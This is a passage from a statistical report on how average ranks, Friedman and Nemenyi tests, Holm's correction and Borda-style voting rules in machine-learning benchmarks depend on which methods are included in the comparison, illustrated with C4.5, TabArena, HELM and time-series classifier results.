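A simpler experiment adds a single model. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used HELM's results for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models on accuracy, running time and length of output, and averaged the three ranks. They then added one more model and repeated the calculation. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 models changed order relative to each other.

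Gordienko and colleagues averaged ranks over three metrics within one subject, whereas the rest of this report averages them over datasets. The arithmetic is the same, but the figure of 44 in 57 probably overstates how often one new method would reverse an order in a comparison over datasets.

Each average covers only three metrics, so a new model that ranks between two others on one metric changes the gap between their average ranks by a third of a place. In the time-series comparison, which averages over 108 datasets, ranking between two methods on one dataset changes the gap by less than a hundredth of a place. Accuracy also conflicts with speed and brevity, so the three metrics disagree more than datasets scored by accuracy usually do. In a separate analysis of smaller groups of models, Gordienko and colleagues looked for sets of metrics whose rankings differed by at most one swapped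 pair on every subject. They found such agreement in 329 of 415 cases when all the metrics were versions of accuracy, but in only 132 of 3,071 when the set included time or length. A subject also counts as having a reversal if just one of the 105 pairs formed by the 15 models reverses.

Their example from high-school world history shows how adding a weak model can change the order of much better ones. Claude 3 Opus was originally third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. The added model, Llama 2, was less accurate than all 15 existing models, so their accuracy ranks stayed the same. But it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus dropped one place on running time while GPT-3.5 kept its place. As a result, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

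### The pool and other choices

A ranking also depends on choices other than the pool of methods. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) varied several of these in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*. They took an existing comparison, on 18 datasets, of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients. They then recomputed the ranking for all 288 combinations of nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of combining results across datasets, one of which was the average rank.

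Almost any method could reach almost any position. Eight of the 13 came first in at least one ranking, and four more came second at best. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a baseline that ignores all information about the individual patient, came third in one. Ten methods were last or joint last at least once. Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who favours one method and changes one choice at a time, keeping whichever option suits it best. Eight methods reached their best position in any of the 288 rankings this way, and 11 of the 13 needed no more than two changes.

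In the study by Nießl and colleagues, the performance measure and the selection of datasets mattered most, and the treatment of missing results mattered least. Changing how results were combined usually had a modest effect, although the largest single shift came from replacing the mean with the median. The study treated the choice of methods as part of its aim and kept the same 13 throughout, so we cannot tell from its results whether that choice matters more or less than the others.

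Adding or removing competing methods can reverse the order of two others without changing either one's scores. Reversals caused by a new selection of datasets or a new performance measure are different because they come with new evidence about the two methods, and readers can argue about which evidence is more relevant.

None of these studies recomputed a sample of published comparisons with other reasonable pools of methods. We therefore have no estimate of how often a published conclusion would change, and we don't know whether the reversals would mostly involve methods that readers already regard as equal. I guess that adding a single method mostly reorders neighbours, because it can change the gap between two methods' average ranks by at most one place. Adding a large group of related methods could change the gap more, so it matters how common such groups are.

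### How near-copies get into a pool

Many pools contain related methods from the start. Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, observed that papers proposing a new classifier usually compare it only with others of the same family, because its developers know that family best. To avoid this, the team ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets, almost all from the UCI repository, a widely used public collection.

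Their solution introduced another kind of near-copy. They wanted every relevant classifier that had an available program, so popular algorithms appeared several times, in versions written for different software packages. They considered comparing these versions interesting in itself. Three of the top five classifiers were random forests, and four of the top ten were support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin. The best random forest ranked first and the best support vector machine second.

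Without the individual scores, it is hard to say whether such a pool favours random forest or the support vector machine in average ranks. A clearly worse version of random forest helps the best one, as any weakened copy does, but an equally good version favours neither rival on average when each wins about half of the datasets. The pool also contained other versions of the support vector machine, so some of these effects would cancel.

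Current benchmarks often include several versions of a method on purpose. *TabArena* tested 16 models, and for 14 of them it reports a version with default settings, a tuned version, and one that combines several tuned configurations into an ensemble. The other two, TabICL and TabDPT, are pretrained models that came without a tuning procedure and appear only with default settings. The full table thus has 44 entries, and *TabArena* does rank them all as separate competitors. The published numbers confirm it: ranks in a pool of 44 must average 22.5, and the 44 average ranks in the table do. Some of them are:

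| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 22.9 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| TabM | neural network | 17.8 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| LightGBM | boosted decision trees | 24.8 | 13.1 | 9.9 |
| CatBoost | boosted decision trees | 14.0 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| TabICL | pretrained model | 16.0 | | |
| TabDPT | pretrained model | 20.3 | | |

RealMLP's average rank is 0.7 places better than TabM's, but that gap also depends on the 42 other entries, including two weaker versions of each method. The average ranks alone do not show which of the two wins on more datasets. Small gaps are normal because neighbours in a table of average ranks are, on average, at most one place apart, however many methods are compared. Here the average gap between neighbours is 0.8 overall and 0.6 among the top ten.

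The weaker versions do not help every model equally. CatBoost's three versions are within 2.4 places of each other and probably often change order between datasets, so the tuned version may help the ensembled one only slightly. RealMLP's other versions are more than nine places behind its best, so they must lose to it more reliably. TabICL and TabDPT have no weaker versions, but they compete with models that do.

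Missing results also create some exact copies. Eight of the 51 datasets suit neither TabICL nor TabPFNv2, another pretrained model. On these, *TabArena* gives TabICL and all three versions of TabPFNv2 the score of the default random forest, so five of the 44 entries tie. A method just above that score and one just below it are then six places apart, instead of the two they would be if only the random forest were between them.

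*TabArena* uses a different pool for its significance tests, with only the best version of each model. Average ranks from the two pools are not comparable with each other. The live leaderboard has since grown, and Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a page that tracks it, lists 64 rated configurations.

### Checking a published table

A reader with the scores, or just the wins, ties and losses of every pair of methods, can work out how far the order of two methods depends on the pool. A's lead over B is their two-method lead plus a separate contribution from each other method, as in the previous section. The least favourable pool for A therefore keeps every third method with a negative contribution and drops all the rest. With $W(C,A)$ again the share of datasets on which C beats A, this gives:

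$$\text{least favourable lead} = \big[W(A,B) - W(B,A)\big] + \sum_{C \neq A,B} \min\big(0,\; W(C,B) - W(C,A)\big)$$

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the most favourable lead. If the least favourable lead is above zero, A ranks ahead of B in every possible pool of methods from the table. If it is below zero, B ranks ahead in at least one pool. Two entries in *TabArena*'s table have about 4.4 trillion possible pools, but you can check this with only 43 numbers, the two-method lead and 42 contributions.

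Demšar's comparison of four versions of C4.5 is small enough to do by hand. When only two versions are ranked, the one with both settings tuned leads the one with only *m* tuned by 0.071 in average rank. Adding plain C4.5 to the comparison increases this lead by 0.036, while adding the version with only *cf* tuned reduces it by 0.071. The lead is therefore 0.107 if plain C4.5 is the only third method, and 0.000 if the *cf*-tuned version is. Removing methods from this table can make the two leading versions tie, but it cannot reverse their order.

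The following table gives the results of the same calculation for all six pairs. The last column is the number of weakened copies of the trailing method that would have to be added to the full table to put that method ahead. Each copy always ranks just below the original.

| Leading method / trailing method | Lead in the full table | Least favourable lead | Most favourable lead | Copies needed to reverse |
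|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tuned / *m* tuned | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.107 | 1 |
| Both tuned / *cf* tuned | 0.929 | 0.357 | 0.929 | 4 |
| Both tuned / plain | 1.179 | 0.643 | 1.179 | 9 |
| *m* tuned / *cf* tuned | 0.893 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 5 |
| *m* tuned / plain | 1.143 | 0.571 | 1.143 | 9 |
| *cf* tuned / plain | 0.250 | 0.071 | 0.250 | 1 |

Removing methods cannot reverse the order of any pair in the table. In every row but the top one, the other methods only add to the lead, so the lead is smallest when the two methods are compared alone. This is common when one method beats another on most datasets, because other methods then have more chances to finish between them where the better one wins. Much of a large lead can therefore come from the other methods in the comparison. The version with both settings tuned is 1.179 places ahead of plain C4.5 in the full table, but only 0.643 ahead when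 the two are compared alone.

The last column covers methods that are not yet in the table. No other kind of added method could reverse the order in fewer additions than weakened copies of the trailing method. The *cf*-tuned version leads plain C4.5 in every pool drawn from the table, but adding one weakened copy of plain C4.5 would put plain C4.5 ahead. This is because the copy would rank between the two on all six datasets where plain C4.5 wins.

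To test an overall winner, a reader repeats the check against each rival. The winner comes first in every pool only if its least favourable lead is positive against every rival. To pass, it must beat each rival on more datasets than it loses, since the pool may consist of just those two. If it fails against a rival, the published order of the two depends on which other methods the paper included, but the rival is not necessarily better.

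The check allows some unrealistic pools, such as one that includes the default version of a model but not its tuned version. To exclude these, a reader can add up the contributions of all versions of each model and count only the models whose total is negative. This narrows the range, but the result then depends on which versions the reader groups together.

The check also requires that every pool use the same datasets. In practice the pool often determines the datasets, because authors drop those on which some method has no result. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues left out four UCR datasets because some of their classifiers had no published results on them. A study without those classifiers could have kept all four, and its average ranks would then differ because both the classifiers and the datasets had changed. A reader should therefore choose one set of datasets, and one way of filling any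 gaps, before running the check.

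## Significance tests built on average ranks

A gap between two average ranks can also be due to chance. On 14 other datasets, the four versions of C4.5 would have had different average ranks and perhaps a different order. The significance tests that Demšar recommended check for this, but they use the average ranks as input, so the result for two methods can change when a third is added to the comparison.

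### Null hypotheses and families of tests

A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the methods perform equally well and any observed differences are due to chance. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant when the p-value falls below a level set in advance, usually 0.05. At that level, they reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The *power* of a test is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. A test with low power misses many real differences, so a p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that two methods are equal.

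The 5% limit applies to each test separately, and comparing seven methods in pairs takes 21 tests. If all seven were equally good and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. The true figure is somewhat lower because tests that share a method are not independent. Demšar's example of a common but questionable procedure is to run these 21 t-tests and list the significant differences.

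The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests in a study. Corrections for multiple testing hold it at 5% by requiring a smaller p-value from each test. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0024 for 21 pairs.

### The Friedman test

Demšar recommended testing in two stages. Researchers first run a Friedman test on all the methods together. If it rejects the null hypothesis that they are all equivalent, researchers run a *post-hoc* test to find which pairs differ.

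If all *k* methods were equivalent, each would have an expected average rank of (*k* + 1)/2. The Friedman statistic measures how far the observed average ranks are from that value on *N* datasets:

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Under the null hypothesis, the Friedman statistic for *k* methods approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. Demšar's rule of thumb is to use this approximation with more than 10 datasets and more than five methods. Exact critical values are available for smaller tables.

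The average ranks of the four versions of C4.5 are 3.143, 2.000, 2.893 and 1.964, and the expected value is 2.5. The squared deviations add up to 1.105, and multiplying by 12 × 14/20 gives 9.28.

Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that this statistic rejects too rarely, and derived a better one from it:

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\,\chi_F^2}{N(k-1) - \chi_F^2}$$

The Iman–Davenport statistic follows an F distribution with *k* − 1 and (*k* − 1)(*N* − 1) degrees of freedom. For Demšar's comparison of four versions of C4.5, it is 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28) = 3.69. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 2.85, so Demšar rejected the hypothesis that the four versions are equivalent. The test does not identify which versions differ.

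### The critical difference and its diagram

To compare every pair, Demšar proposed the Nemenyi test, which dates from 1963. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one *critical difference* apart:

$$CD = q_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the gap between two average ranks. If every order of the *k* methods is equally likely, the difference between two methods' ranks on one dataset has variance *k*(*k* + 1)/6, and averaging over *N* datasets divides this by *N*. The multiplier *q* is the number of standard errors a gap must reach to be significant when the family-wise error rate is held at the chosen level. At 5% it is 1.960 for two methods, 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten.

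For the four versions of C4.5, the critical difference at the 5% level is 1.25. The largest gap in average rank, between plain C4.5 and the version with both settings tuned, is only 1.179, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant differences even though the Friedman test rejected the null hypothesis. Demšar attributed this to the lower power of the post-hoc test and reported that it happened in only a few of his thousand experiments. At the 10% level the critical difference is 1.12, so plain C4.5 is significantly worse than the version with both settings tuned and the version with only *m* tuned, for which the gap is 1.143.

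Demšar's *critical difference diagram*, or CD diagram, places each method on a horizontal axis at its average rank, with the best on the right. A bar above the axis shows the length of the critical difference, and thick lines connect groups of methods whose average ranks are not significantly different. In the diagram for C4.5 at the 10% level, one line connects the three tuned versions and another connects plain C4.5 with the version that tunes only *cf*. Demšar concluded that the data are insufficient to place this shared version in either group, since it cannot come from two different populations.

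### Comparing with a control, and Holm's procedure

Often a researcher wants to know only whether some new methods improve on one existing method, the *control*. That takes *k* − 1 comparisons instead of *k*(*k* − 1)/2, so the correction for multiple testing can be milder, provided the researcher chose this question before seeing the results.

The Bonferroni-Dunn test divides 0.05 by *k* − 1. It can also be written as a critical difference in average rank, which is 1.16 when plain C4.5 is the control. The version with both settings tuned beats plain C4.5 by more than this, and the version with only *m* tuned falls just short.

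Holm's procedure, from 1979, is more powerful and needs no extra assumptions. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/(*k* − 1), the next with 0.05/(*k* − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The thresholds can rise because each rejection leaves fewer hypotheses that could still be true. For C4.5, the gaps divided by the standard error of 0.488 give these p-values:

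| Version compared with plain C4.5 | Gap in average rank | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tuned | 1.179 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| *m* tuned | 1.143 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| *cf* tuned | 0.250 | 0.607 | 0.050 |

Holm's procedure rejects the first two hypotheses. Hochberg's and Hommel's procedures, which work from the largest p-value, give the same result here. Demšar cited work showing that they gain little over Holm's in practice. The gap of 1.143 between plain C4.5 and the *m*-tuned version is significant under Holm's procedure and under the Nemenyi test at 10%, but not under the Bonferroni-Dunn or Nemenyi test at 5%.

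### Sharper corrections for all pairs

Reviews that compare existing methods have no natural control, so they need a correction that covers every pair. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, argued that the Nemenyi test is too conservative for this. They ranked five classifiers on 30 datasets, computed a p-value for each of the ten pairs from the average ranks, and applied four corrections to the same ten p-values:

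| Correction | Significant pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
| Nemenyi | 4 |
| Holm | 5 |
| Shaffer | 6 |
| Bergmann-Hommel | 8 |

The Shaffer and Bergmann-Hommel procedures use the logical connections between hypotheses. If A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both, so at least one other hypothesis must also be false. With five methods, at most six of the nine remaining hypotheses can be true after one rejection, so Shaffer's next threshold is 0.05/6, while Holm's is 0.05/9. The Bergmann-Hommel procedure checks every logically consistent combination of true hypotheses. There are 51 such combinations for five methods and 21,146 for nine, so the computation soon becomes heavy.

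The choice of correction procedure can make a large difference to the p-value for a single pair. The comparison between naive Bayes and the rule learner CN2 had a p-value of 0.0247 before correction. After correction it was 0.247 under Nemenyi, 0.074 under both Holm and Shaffer, and 0.038 under Bergmann-Hommel. García and Herrera recommended Shaffer's procedure for general use and Bergmann-Hommel when the differences between methods are small. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) applies Bergmann-Hommel to the 21 pairs of seven algorithms and shows the results in CD diagrams.

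All four corrections start from p-values based on average ranks. A sharper correction therefore finds more differences, but these still depend on the pool.

### Experiments on power

Demšar measured how often the tests reject the null hypothesis on real data. He recorded the accuracy of seven learning algorithms, including C4.5 and two of its tuned versions, on 40 datasets. He then drew ten datasets at random, ran the tests, and repeated this 1,000 times. To simulate larger differences, he could also bias the draw towards datasets on which one algorithm did better than another.

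In comparisons of two methods, the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the sizes of their differences, rejected the null hypothesis more often than t-tests in almost all cases. The sign test, which only counts wins, was much weaker. With all seven methods, the Friedman test rejected more often than analysis of variance when the algorithms were similar, and about as often when they differed more. The Nemenyi test rejected more often than the Tukey test, its counterpart for analysis of variance. In comparisons with a control, Holm's and Hochberg's procedures gave practically equal results.

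These experiments measure how readily a test rejects, which is related to its power but not the same. Nobody knows which of the algorithms truly differ, and Demšar explained that the right answer depends on the kind of difference a researcher wants to detect. He took the results as a sign that real scores violate the assumptions of the t-test and analysis of variance, which is plausible because those tests should otherwise reject more often. García and Herrera ran similar experiments with samples of ten datasets drawn from 50. In their experiments, the Bergmann-Hommel procedure rejected most often and the Nemenyi test least often.

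Demšar also measured how often two samples of ten datasets give the same test result. When a test rejects the null hypothesis in half of the samples, two researchers using different datasets reach the same conclusion only half the time. He therefore advised using as many datasets as possible. But he used the same seven algorithms whenever he compared the post-hoc tests, so his experiments could not show whether the result for a pair of algorithms depends on the other five.

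### How the pool enters twice

The pool affects the Nemenyi test through both sides of the comparison. Other methods change the gap between two average ranks when they land between them, and the number of methods, *k*, changes the critical difference. The following table shows the second effect at the 5% level. The last column is the number of datasets needed before a gap of exactly one place is significant:

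| Methods in the pool | CD on 14 datasets | Datasets needed for a gap of one place |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 11 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 22 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 38 |
| 7 | 2.41 | 82 |
| 10 | 3.62 | 184 |

(The entry for two methods relies on a normal approximation that is poor for so few datasets. An exact sign test needs six.)

If A beats B on every dataset and no other method ever ranks between them, their average ranks differ by one. With four methods and 14 datasets, this difference is not significant under the Nemenyi test, although if A and B were equally good, one would beat the other on all 14 datasets only about once in 8,000 tries.

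Plain C4.5 and the *m*-tuned version differ significantly when compared alone, but not in a pool of four methods. In the pool of two, the gap between their average ranks is 0.571 and the critical difference is 0.52. In the pool of four, the gap doubles to 1.143, but the critical difference rises to 1.25. The two-method result is borderline, since the exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.057.

Studies that compare many methods on few datasets have the most trouble detecting differences. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven frameworks on six datasets, which gives a critical difference of 3.68 places when the largest possible gap is six. *Outlier detection in mixed-attribute data* (2025) has a critical difference of 3.77 for 11 methods on 16 datasets. The test can still detect many differences if the gaps are wide enough.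 *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 ways of combining a language model's internal activations, using only 11 concepts as test cases, and reports 77 significant pairs out of 171. By the Nemenyi formula, the average ranks in each of those pairs must differ by about eight places or more.

### Three examples from Benavoli and colleagues

Benavoli and colleagues argued that researchers should stop using post-hoc tests based on average ranks, and gave three examples of what goes wrong. They used the Nemenyi test's formula but replaced *q* with a normal critical value, which they Bonferroni-corrected when testing several pairs.

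Their first example uses the five methods and 20 datasets described earlier, in which A and B each beat the other on ten datasets by the same margin. When only A and B are compared, the p-value is 1, the strongest possible result for the null hypothesis. When C, D and E are added, the average ranks are 4.0 for A and 2.5 for B. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the threshold of 1.4, so the difference between A and B counts as significant even though they are evenly matched.

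The test correctly rejects its null hypothesis, which is that A and B have the same expected average rank in the pool of five. This rejection is not evidence that B beats A more often, or by more, though readers usually interpret a missing line in a CD diagram that way.

In the second example, the test based on average ranks rarely detects a real difference between A and B because of the other methods in the comparison. Across datasets, A's scores have a mean of 0 and B's have a mean of 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and higher is better. C, D and E have means of 5, 6 and 7, so they almost always beat both. Benavoli and colleagues simulated comparisons of A and B on 20 datasets, without correcting for multiple tests. The sign test had a power of 0.94, and the test based on average ranks had a power of 0.046.

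Adding the three strong methods leaves the gap between A and B unchanged but raises the variance the test assumes for that gap from 1/*N* to 5/*N*. For a significant result, B needs to win on at least 15 of the 20 datasets when there are two methods, and on all 20 when there are five. B beats A on about 86% of datasets, so it often wins at least 15 but rarely all 20.

The third example uses real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Hidden naive Bayes is a refinement of naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent within each class. Whether the difference between the two is significant depends on which two classifiers complete a pool of four:

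| Other two classifiers | Average rank, hidden naive Bayes | Average rank, naive Bayes | Gap in standard errors (threshold 2.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J48 and AODE | 2.324 | 3.083 | 3.06 |
| J48 and J48 graft | 2.287 | 2.898 | 2.46 |

J48 is a decision tree, J48 graft is a variant of it, and AODE is another refinement of naive Bayes. Both pools have four methods, so the standard error is the same and only the gap in ranks changes. Replacing AODE with J48 graft reduces that gap by a total of eight places over the 54 datasets.

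The difference between hidden naive Bayes and naive Bayes was significant in seven of the ten possible pools of four classifiers, nine of the ten pools of five, and three of the five pools of six.

In this example, the seven classifiers form 21 pairs. For four of them, whether the difference was significant varied between pools of the same size. One of the four was naive Bayes and its locally weighted version, whose difference was significant in nine of ten pools of four classifiers but only five of ten pools of five. This is a single collection of classifiers, several of them closely related, so the proportion of affected pairs may be different elsewhere.

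Benavoli and colleagues also pointed out that the Nemenyi test doesn't guarantee its family-wise error rate. It computes the standard error as if all orders of the methods were equally likely, which makes little sense once the Friedman test has rejected that hypothesis. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and C always finishes between them. A and B are then two places apart on every dataset, with either one ahead, so the variance of their difference is 4. The formula for three methods gives 3 × 4/6 = 2. With many datasets, a Friedman test followed by a Nemenyi test at the 5% level would find a significant difference between A and B about 8% of the time.

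### Testing two methods on their own scores

Benavoli and colleagues recommended replacing the post-hoc test with a Wilcoxon signed-ranks test or a sign test on each pair of methods. Demšar had already recommended the Wilcoxon test for studies with only two methods.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between two methods' scores on each dataset and ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs. It then adds up the ranks of the differences that favour each method. For plain C4.5 and the *m*-tuned version, the sums are 12 and 93. With 14 datasets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so the difference is significant. None of these numbers depends on the other two versions of C4.5. For hidden naive Bayes against naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0002 in every pool of methods.

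Wilcoxon's test ranks the differences between two classifiers across datasets, so it assumes that a larger difference on one dataset means more than a smaller one on another. This is a mild form of the common-scale assumption that average ranks avoid. The test also assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. The sign test makes neither assumption, but Demšar judged it too weak to be generally useful. Benavoli and colleagues based the choice between the two tests on whether symmetry is a reasonable assumption for the data.

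According to Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, researchers increasingly use Wilcoxon's test instead of Nemenyi's when they draw CD diagrams, usually with Holm's correction. The lines in these diagrams come from tests between pairs of methods, but the positions on the axis are average ranks, so the order of the methods still depends on which methods are compared.

### How Holm's correction brings the pool back

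Benavoli and colleagues still wanted researchers to correct for the number of pairs, which makes the result depend on the pool of methods again. In Holm's procedure, a pair's threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of pairs in the study whose p-values are at least as large as its own. Adding other methods doesn't change the pair's p-value, but it may lower the threshold.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues published the Wilcoxon p-values for five time-series classifiers on 108 datasets: MultiROCKET, ROCKET, InceptionTime, H-InceptionTime (a hybrid version of InceptionTime) and ResNet. These are enough to work out the effect of leaving one out. The four pairs that include ResNet have p-values of at most 0.0001 and are significant either way. The table gives Holm's thresholds for the pairs that come next:

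| Pair | p-value | Threshold, all five | Threshold without InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | |
| MultiROCKET and ROCKET | 0.0023 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |

The difference between MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime is not significant when all five classifiers are compared, but it becomes significant if InceptionTime is left out. InceptionTime is hard to distinguish from ROCKET (p = 0.1549) and H-InceptionTime (p = 0.0489), and each of these unclear pairs makes the significance threshold stricter for the clearer ones.

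Leaving out ResNet instead would not help, because its pairs all have smaller p-values. Removing them lowers the number of pairs and the number already rejected equally, so the later thresholds stay the same. Under Holm's correction, adding a method can make a significant difference non-significant but never the reverse, whereas under the Nemenyi test it can do either.

To see how far the verdicts vary, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues took four strong classifiers (DrCIF, HC2, Hydra and MultiRocket) and added four others from a collection of 23, so that every pool had eight methods and 28 pairs. They then recorded which of the differences among the original four were significant. Four different patterns appeared:

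| Pattern of significant differences | Sets of four added classifiers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| i | 123 | 3% |
| ii | 1,876 | 48% |
| iii | 680 | 18% |
| iv | 1,197 | 31% |

The counts add up to 3,876, the number of ways to choose four classifiers from the remaining 19. The most common pattern covers less than half of the pools, so no single set of verdicts is typical. Every pool has the same number of pairs, so the variation comes entirely from how clear-cut the added pairs are. A second group of four, BOSS, Catch22, TSF and WEASEL, also produced four patterns. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues chose both groups as illustrations, and other groups may be more stable.

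The same mechanism explains why the difference between DrCIF and InceptionTime became significant when STSF replaced ResNet in the earlier example. Their Wilcoxon p-value was the same in both pools, but Holm's threshold changed.

### Whether to correct for multiple tests

The case for correction is that uncorrected tests produce many false findings in a large study. A leaderboard with 44 methods has 946 pairs. If all the methods were equally good, about 47 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance, and a researcher who reported only those pairs would appear to have found many real differences.

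Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues think it is more important to control the risk of a false finding for each pair of methods than for the study as a whole. They object that two studies with exactly the same evidence about two methods can reach different verdicts because one included more competitors. Someone who wants to claim that a new method is not significantly worse than the best existing one can therefore cheat by adding enough methods to the comparison. Corrections for multiple tests also make a study more likely to miss a real difference, and the group sees no reason to treat false findings as the worse mistake.

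They also argue that an honest correction would have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded during development, which is not feasible. This seems to me their weakest argument against correcting, because unreported variants also make uncorrected p-values too optimistic. It is a better argument against taking any benchmark p-value literally. They make that argument too, on the grounds that researchers often choose methods and settings that already do well on the benchmark's datasets and then test them on the same datasets.

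Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A claim about which pairs in a table differ needs a correction for the whole table, but a claim about two methods chosen before anyone saw the results does not need one, however many other methods the paper lists. A paper can serve both kinds of reader by printing the uncorrected two-method p-value for each pair, as Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues do in their Multiple Comparison Matrix. Readers can then apply a correction for the pairs that interest them, which they can't do when a CD diagram shows only lines. Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and colleagues (2017) argued for replacing these tests with Bayesian ones.

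### Current use

The original procedure remains common despite these criticisms. *MARS* (2026), which proposes rank statistics that account for magnitude, says that the Nemenyi test is widely adopted because CD diagrams are visually simple, but that it is prone to missing differences when there are few datasets. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) calls Demšar's procedure "a standard approach". It compares methods for calibration, which adjusts a classifier's predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. It orders the methods mainly by mean win rate, and also reports Elo ratings, average improvements, and Friedman and Nemenyi tests with a CD diagram for each of its seven benchmarks.

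The CD diagrams in *CalArena* show average ranks over experiments, each of which is one classifier on one dataset. One benchmark has 832 experiments, from eight classifiers on 104 datasets. Demšar's tests require independent observations, and results from eight classifiers trained on the same data are probably not independent. If the test treats all 832 experiments as separate, the critical difference is about 2.8 times smaller than it would be with 104. Berta and colleagues avoided this problem in their confidence intervals for this benchmark by resampling whole datasets. The ImageNet benchmark, which also has a CD diagram, consists of eight classifiers on a single dataset. By Demšar's definition its sample size is one, so its significant differences can be evidence about other classifiers on ImageNet but not about other datasets.

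## Average rank as a voting rule

Average ranks, and the tests built on them, change with the pool of methods for a reason long known to people who study elections. A benchmark is like an election in which the datasets are voters and the methods are candidates. Each dataset provides a ranking of the methods, like a ballot, and the benchmark needs a rule for combining these rankings into one. *Social choice theory*, the field that studies such rules, offers alternatives to the average rank and shows the drawbacks of each.

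### Borda count and mean win rate

The Borda count, which awards a point for every candidate beaten on each ballot, goes back to the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda in 1781. Without ties, a method with rank *r* among *k* methods beats *k* − *r* of them, so over *N* datasets:

$$\text{Borda score}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (k - r_{ij}) = N\,(k - R_j)$$

$$\text{mean win rate}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{k - r_{ij}}{k-1} = \frac{k - R_j}{k-1}$$

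Both scores rise as the average rank *R* falls, and *k* and *N* are the same for every method. The average rank and both scores therefore put the methods in the same order, so a rank reversal in one also occurs in the others.

Several well-known leaderboards use one of these rules. MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, compares models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar uses. Its multilingual extension, *MMTEB* (2025), ranks models by Borda count with each task as a voter. The English version does the same, according to the *LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that competes on it. The HELM language-model tests used the mean win rate for several years. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explained that the tests use different metrics, which makes an average of the scores hard to interpret. They also acknowledged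 that the mean win rate depends on which models are compared. Newer HELM leaderboards have moved away from the mean win rate. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), for example, compares models by mean score over seven Arabic benchmarks.

Voters have a right to an equal say, but datasets do not, because a benchmark's designers choose how many of each kind to include. MTEB's English version has 41 tasks, of which ten test retrieval, nine test sentence similarity and only one tests summarisation. Each task has one vote, so retrieval counts ten times as much as summarisation. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), a set of eight voting rules for benchmarks, lets users give each group of tasks equal weight instead.

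The three summaries can come apart when methods tie, because published definitions of the mean win rate treat ties differently. In Demšar's comparison of four versions of C4.5, the order of the top two depends on the definition:

| Treatment of a tie | Wins, both settings tuned | Wins, *m* tuned |
|---|---|---|
| No win for either method | 26 | 25 |
| Half a win for each | 28.5 | 28 |
| A full win for each | 31 | 31 |

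Average ranks count a tie as half a win for each method. So does the "tournament" form of the Borda count, which MTEB uses for ties. Zhang and Hardt count only strict wins in the win rate, which doubles the lead of the version with both settings tuned. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues count a tie as a win for both methods, which makes the two versions level.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

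*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that the order of two candidates depend only on how voters order those two. If the order of A and B stays the same on every dataset, it must also stay the same in the overall ranking, whatever happens to C.

Average rank fails this even when the set of methods stays the same. In the ten-dataset example of a weakened copy, A beats B on six datasets, and on the other four the order is B, C, A. B has the better average rank, 1.6 to A's 1.8. Suppose C gets worse and drops to last place on those four datasets. A's average rank improves to 1.4 and B's stays at 1.6, so A is now ahead, although neither method's scores have changed.

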